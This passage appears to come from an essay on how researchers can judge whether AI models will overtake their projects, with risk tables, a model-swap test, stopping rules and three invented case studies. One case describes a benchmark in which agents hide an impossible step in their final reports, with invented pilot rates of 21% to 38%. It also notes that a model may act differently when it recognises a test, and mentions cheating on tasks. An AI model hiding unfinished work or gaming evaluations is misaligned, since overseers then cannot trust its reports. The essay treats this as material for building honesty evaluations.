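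For example, suppose that a tenth of all problems are easy for AI, and that each new model has a 50% chance of solving each of these but only a 1.1% chance of solving each of the others. The average chance is still 6%. The first model solves about half of the easy problems and hardly any of the others, so the next model has only a 3.7% chance of solving a problem that the first one didn't.

| Assumption | Risk after 8 models |
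|---|---|
| p stays at 6% | 39% |
| p starts at 6% and rises by a quarter with each model | 73% |
| A tenth of problems are easy for AI, and the rest are hard | 18% |

All three rows start from the same 6%. AI's scores on First Proof rose steeply during 2026, while GPT-5 kept failing the same third of the tasks near its horizon, so both effects are real. Nobody has the data to say which is stronger for a given field, so an estimate of 39% means a risk somewhere between about 20% and 75%.

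The chance p also depends on whether anyone tries the problem. If a model would succeed half the time but there is only a one-in-ten chance that anyone will run it on the problem, p is 5%. Falling prices make an attempt more likely. An attempt that costs $300 today would cost about $23 in a year at Roodman and Bye's average rate, and at that price a company could afford to try every open question in a field.

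### Trying the whole task first

The easiest check is to give the complete task to the best current model before starting. The researcher should give the model plenty of time and all the materials a new colleague would get, and should read its work as well as its score, since GPT-5.6 Sol's results show how misleading a score can be. If the project is to build a system, the researcher should ask the model both to do the system's job and to build the system.

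One failed attempt is weak evidence that a model can't do a task. A model that succeeds on 26% of attempts will still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time, so ten failures only rule out success rates above roughly a quarter. If a program can check the answers, even a model with a 5% success rate may finish the job by trying repeatedly.

A partial failure is more informative than a score of zero. If a model does nine of ten steps correctly and fails only the last, the next release may complete the task. The failed step may also be the only one worth a project of its own.

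### The model-swap test

The model-swap test measures whether a method helps more or less as models improve. A team runs an older and a newer model on the same tasks, each with and without the method, and compares how much the method helps each model. Suppose the team uses 500 programming problems to test two methods. One is a prompt that lists common mistakes, and the other is a program that runs the model's code and returns detailed measurements of what went wrong.

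| | Older model alone | Older model with method | Benefit | Newer model alone | Newer model with method | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 52% | 66% | 14 points | 74% | 79% | 5 points |
| Measurements | 30% | 33% | 3 points | 50% | 63% | 13 points |

The models' scores without either method differ because the team tests each method on the kind of problem it is meant for. The prompt removed 29% of the older model's failures but only 19% of the newer one's, so its benefit is shrinking both in points and as a share of failures. If it keeps shrinking at the same rate, the prompt will add about two points to the next model's score. The measurements removed 4% of the older model's failures and 26% of the newer one's, perhaps because the older model couldn't interpret them. The team should drop the prompt and develop the measurements, although the prompt looked far better on the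 older model.

If the four results in each row are independent, the change in benefit has a standard error of about four points with 500 tasks and about nine with 100. The changes here are 9 and 10 points, which could easily arise by chance with 100 tasks. Giving every model the same tasks usually reduces the standard error.

A third model, especially one from another company, makes the test much more convincing, because two models can differ for reasons unrelated to their strength. The team also has to adjust the method separately for each model. Otherwise the method's benefit may seem to shrink only because the prompt suits the older model better.

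Older models can become unavailable before anyone runs the test. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models in January, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. A team can avoid this by including open models, which it can store, and by saving every answer from the rest.

### What would be left?

Before starting, a team can also write the summary of its final paper as if the next model could do the whole task. If the paper's only claim was that a new system does the task better than existing ones, the summary will have no result to report. The team will still have something to publish if it has also collected records that nobody else has, or explained why earlier methods fail.

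This exercise often changes the order of the work more than the topic. A team that plans to spend a year building a system and then test it with users could start by studying what users need, because those findings will still be useful if a general model replaces the system.

### Reviews and stopping rules

A project that passes these checks can fail them three months later, so the team should decide in advance when to repeat them. It should do so at least once per quarter, and could also do so whenever a new model takes the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Without a schedule, people tend to check only when they suspect bad news, or to put off checking for fear of it.

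At each review, the team repeats the whole-task trial and the model-swap test with the new model. These tests have to be quick. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure one model's time horizon. If a team spent that long each time a new model took the lead, which happens every seven weeks, reviews would take up 14% to 29% of its time. A saved set of 50 tasks that runs overnight would be enough to show whether a fuller test is needed.

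The team should also write down its stopping conditions before it has invested much. It might decide to stop developing a system if a general model comes within two points of the system's score at two reviews in a row. Requiring two reviews guards against a lucky run. A team working on a proof might decide to stop if someone publishes a complete proof and an expert or a computer confirms it.

A team that stops a project can sometimes keep working on the same subject. If a general model can now do what the team's system was built to do, the team can study where that model still fails. If the team's theorem has been overtaken, it can examine whether the method of proof works for other cases. Such questions are easier to find at the start of a project, when nobody is disappointed, than in the week after the announcement of the result that overtakes it.

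The decision whether to continue a project should depend only on the time remaining. A team with 14 weeks left will face about two changes of leading model, and at a 6% risk each, its chance of being overtaken is about 12%. The 39% risk at the beginning and the money already spent are no longer relevant.

Publishing reusable parts early limits the loss if a project is overtaken. A dataset released in month four has eight more months to be useful than one released with the final paper in month twelve. Publishing a partial proof secures credit for that part, though it may also help somebody with a stronger model finish the rest.

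Because forecasts are so poor, a research group should also avoid staking all its projects on one forecast. If two projects each have a 39% risk of being overtaken, the chance of losing both is 15% if the risks are independent, but 39% if the same advance would overtake both. One theorem and one study that has to follow patients for a year are therefore a safer combination than two theorems in the same field. Forecasts about which kinds of research AI will automate first justify shifting some effort, but they are too unreliable to justify dropping everything that AI might do later.

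The three projects below are invented, as are their test results.

### A specialised legal model

A university group plans to spend 18 months training an 8-billion-parameter model on court decisions so that it can answer questions about tenancy law. In 2024 this plan would have followed conventional advice. *Artifacts vs Insights* told doctoral students not to compete with the big companies on general language models, but suggested specialized domains such as legal text.

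The group first writes 400 questions and has lawyers answer them. The best general model gets 86% right, and the group's prototype gets 81%. In the model-swap test, legal training raises an older base model's score by 15 points, from 55% to 70%, but a newer one's by only 6, from 73% to 79%.

The prototype is also 20 times cheaper to run than the general model. If the general model's running cost falls 13-fold per year, the prototype would lose this advantage in about 14 months, before the project ended.

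Instead of training the model, the group should publish the questions and the lawyers' answers within a few months, then study the 14% of questions that the general model gets wrong. If the mistakes mostly involve recent local rulings, for instance, a well-kept collection of those rulings would help every later model.

The conclusion is less certain if a court offers the group confidential files that cannot be shared with an outside company. The court could still run an open general model on its own computers, so the fair comparison is between that model with access to the files and the same model after training on them. Since nobody can know the result without trying it, a two-month trial would be more reasonable than an 18-month commitment, which would not be justified.

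### A reusable evaluation of AI agents

A small team wants to spend nine months building a test of whether agents admit leaving a task unfinished. Each task contains an impossible step, such as opening a file that doesn't exist, and the team checks whether the agent's final report mentions it.

When the team asks the best current model to design the whole evaluation, most of the tasks it produces are easy to recognise as tests, which is consistent with METR's experience of AI-designed evaluations. In the team's pilot, an older model hides the problem in 38% of its reports, its successor in 21%, and the newest model from another company in 33%. The test distinguishes between the models, and greater ability alone does not seem to stop them hiding the problem.

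The team should start now and build the test so that anyone can add a model in an afternoon. Because benchmarks saturate quickly, the team should put much of its effort into a program that produces new tasks. If one version becomes too easy, the program and the records of older models will still be useful.

The team should decide what counts as cheating before it sees the results, keep complete records, and publish the score under more than one definition of cheating. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. If a model seems to succeed on 50% of tasks but 16% of those successes are invalid, its real success rate is 42%.

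If later models hid problems less often, the result would be hard to interpret. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. A later model might admit every problem because it is more honest, or because it recognises the test. The team could compare its results with records of ordinary use, if a company will share them. Without such records, the evaluation may stay useful for finding dishonest agents but become poor evidence that an agent is honest.

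### A three-year thesis on one open problem

A doctoral student wants to spend three years proving one conjecture in combinatorics. At the current pace, 22 new leading models will appear in that time. If p, the chance that each new model proves the conjecture, stays at 6%, the risk that AI proves it before the student finishes is 74%. The risk is 29% if a tenth of problems are easy for AI and the rest are hard, as in the earlier example. If p rises by a quarter with each model, AI is almost certain to prove the conjecture first.

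The student runs the best public model on the conjecture ten times, and it fails every time. This makes it less likely that the problem is easy. But the student can't find out whether someone has already tried a stronger, unreleased model on it.

A thesis that depends entirely on this proof is a bad bet unless the student would be content with the training alone. The student could instead make the conjecture one part of a broader subject and aim to publish a special case in the first nine months. Only about six new leaders will appear by then, which reduces the risk for that part to 31% if p stays constant. Later chapters could explain which methods fail and why, and apply those that work to related problems.

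The student and supervisor should agree in advance what the student will do if somebody else proves the conjecture first. The student might spend a month studying the proof, then either extend it or move to a related problem that the best models have failed to solve. The university also has to agree, since the plan is of little use if the examiners accept only a proof of the original conjecture.

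Even this plan may fail, because a model that can prove the conjecture may also extend the proof and solve the related problems. If p mostly falls as the easy problems disappear, the student has a good chance of finishing something new. If p rises quickly, models will overtake the broader thesis too, only later. The first two or three reviews should give some indication of how p is changing, because the student will see whether each new model gets further with the conjecture than the one before.
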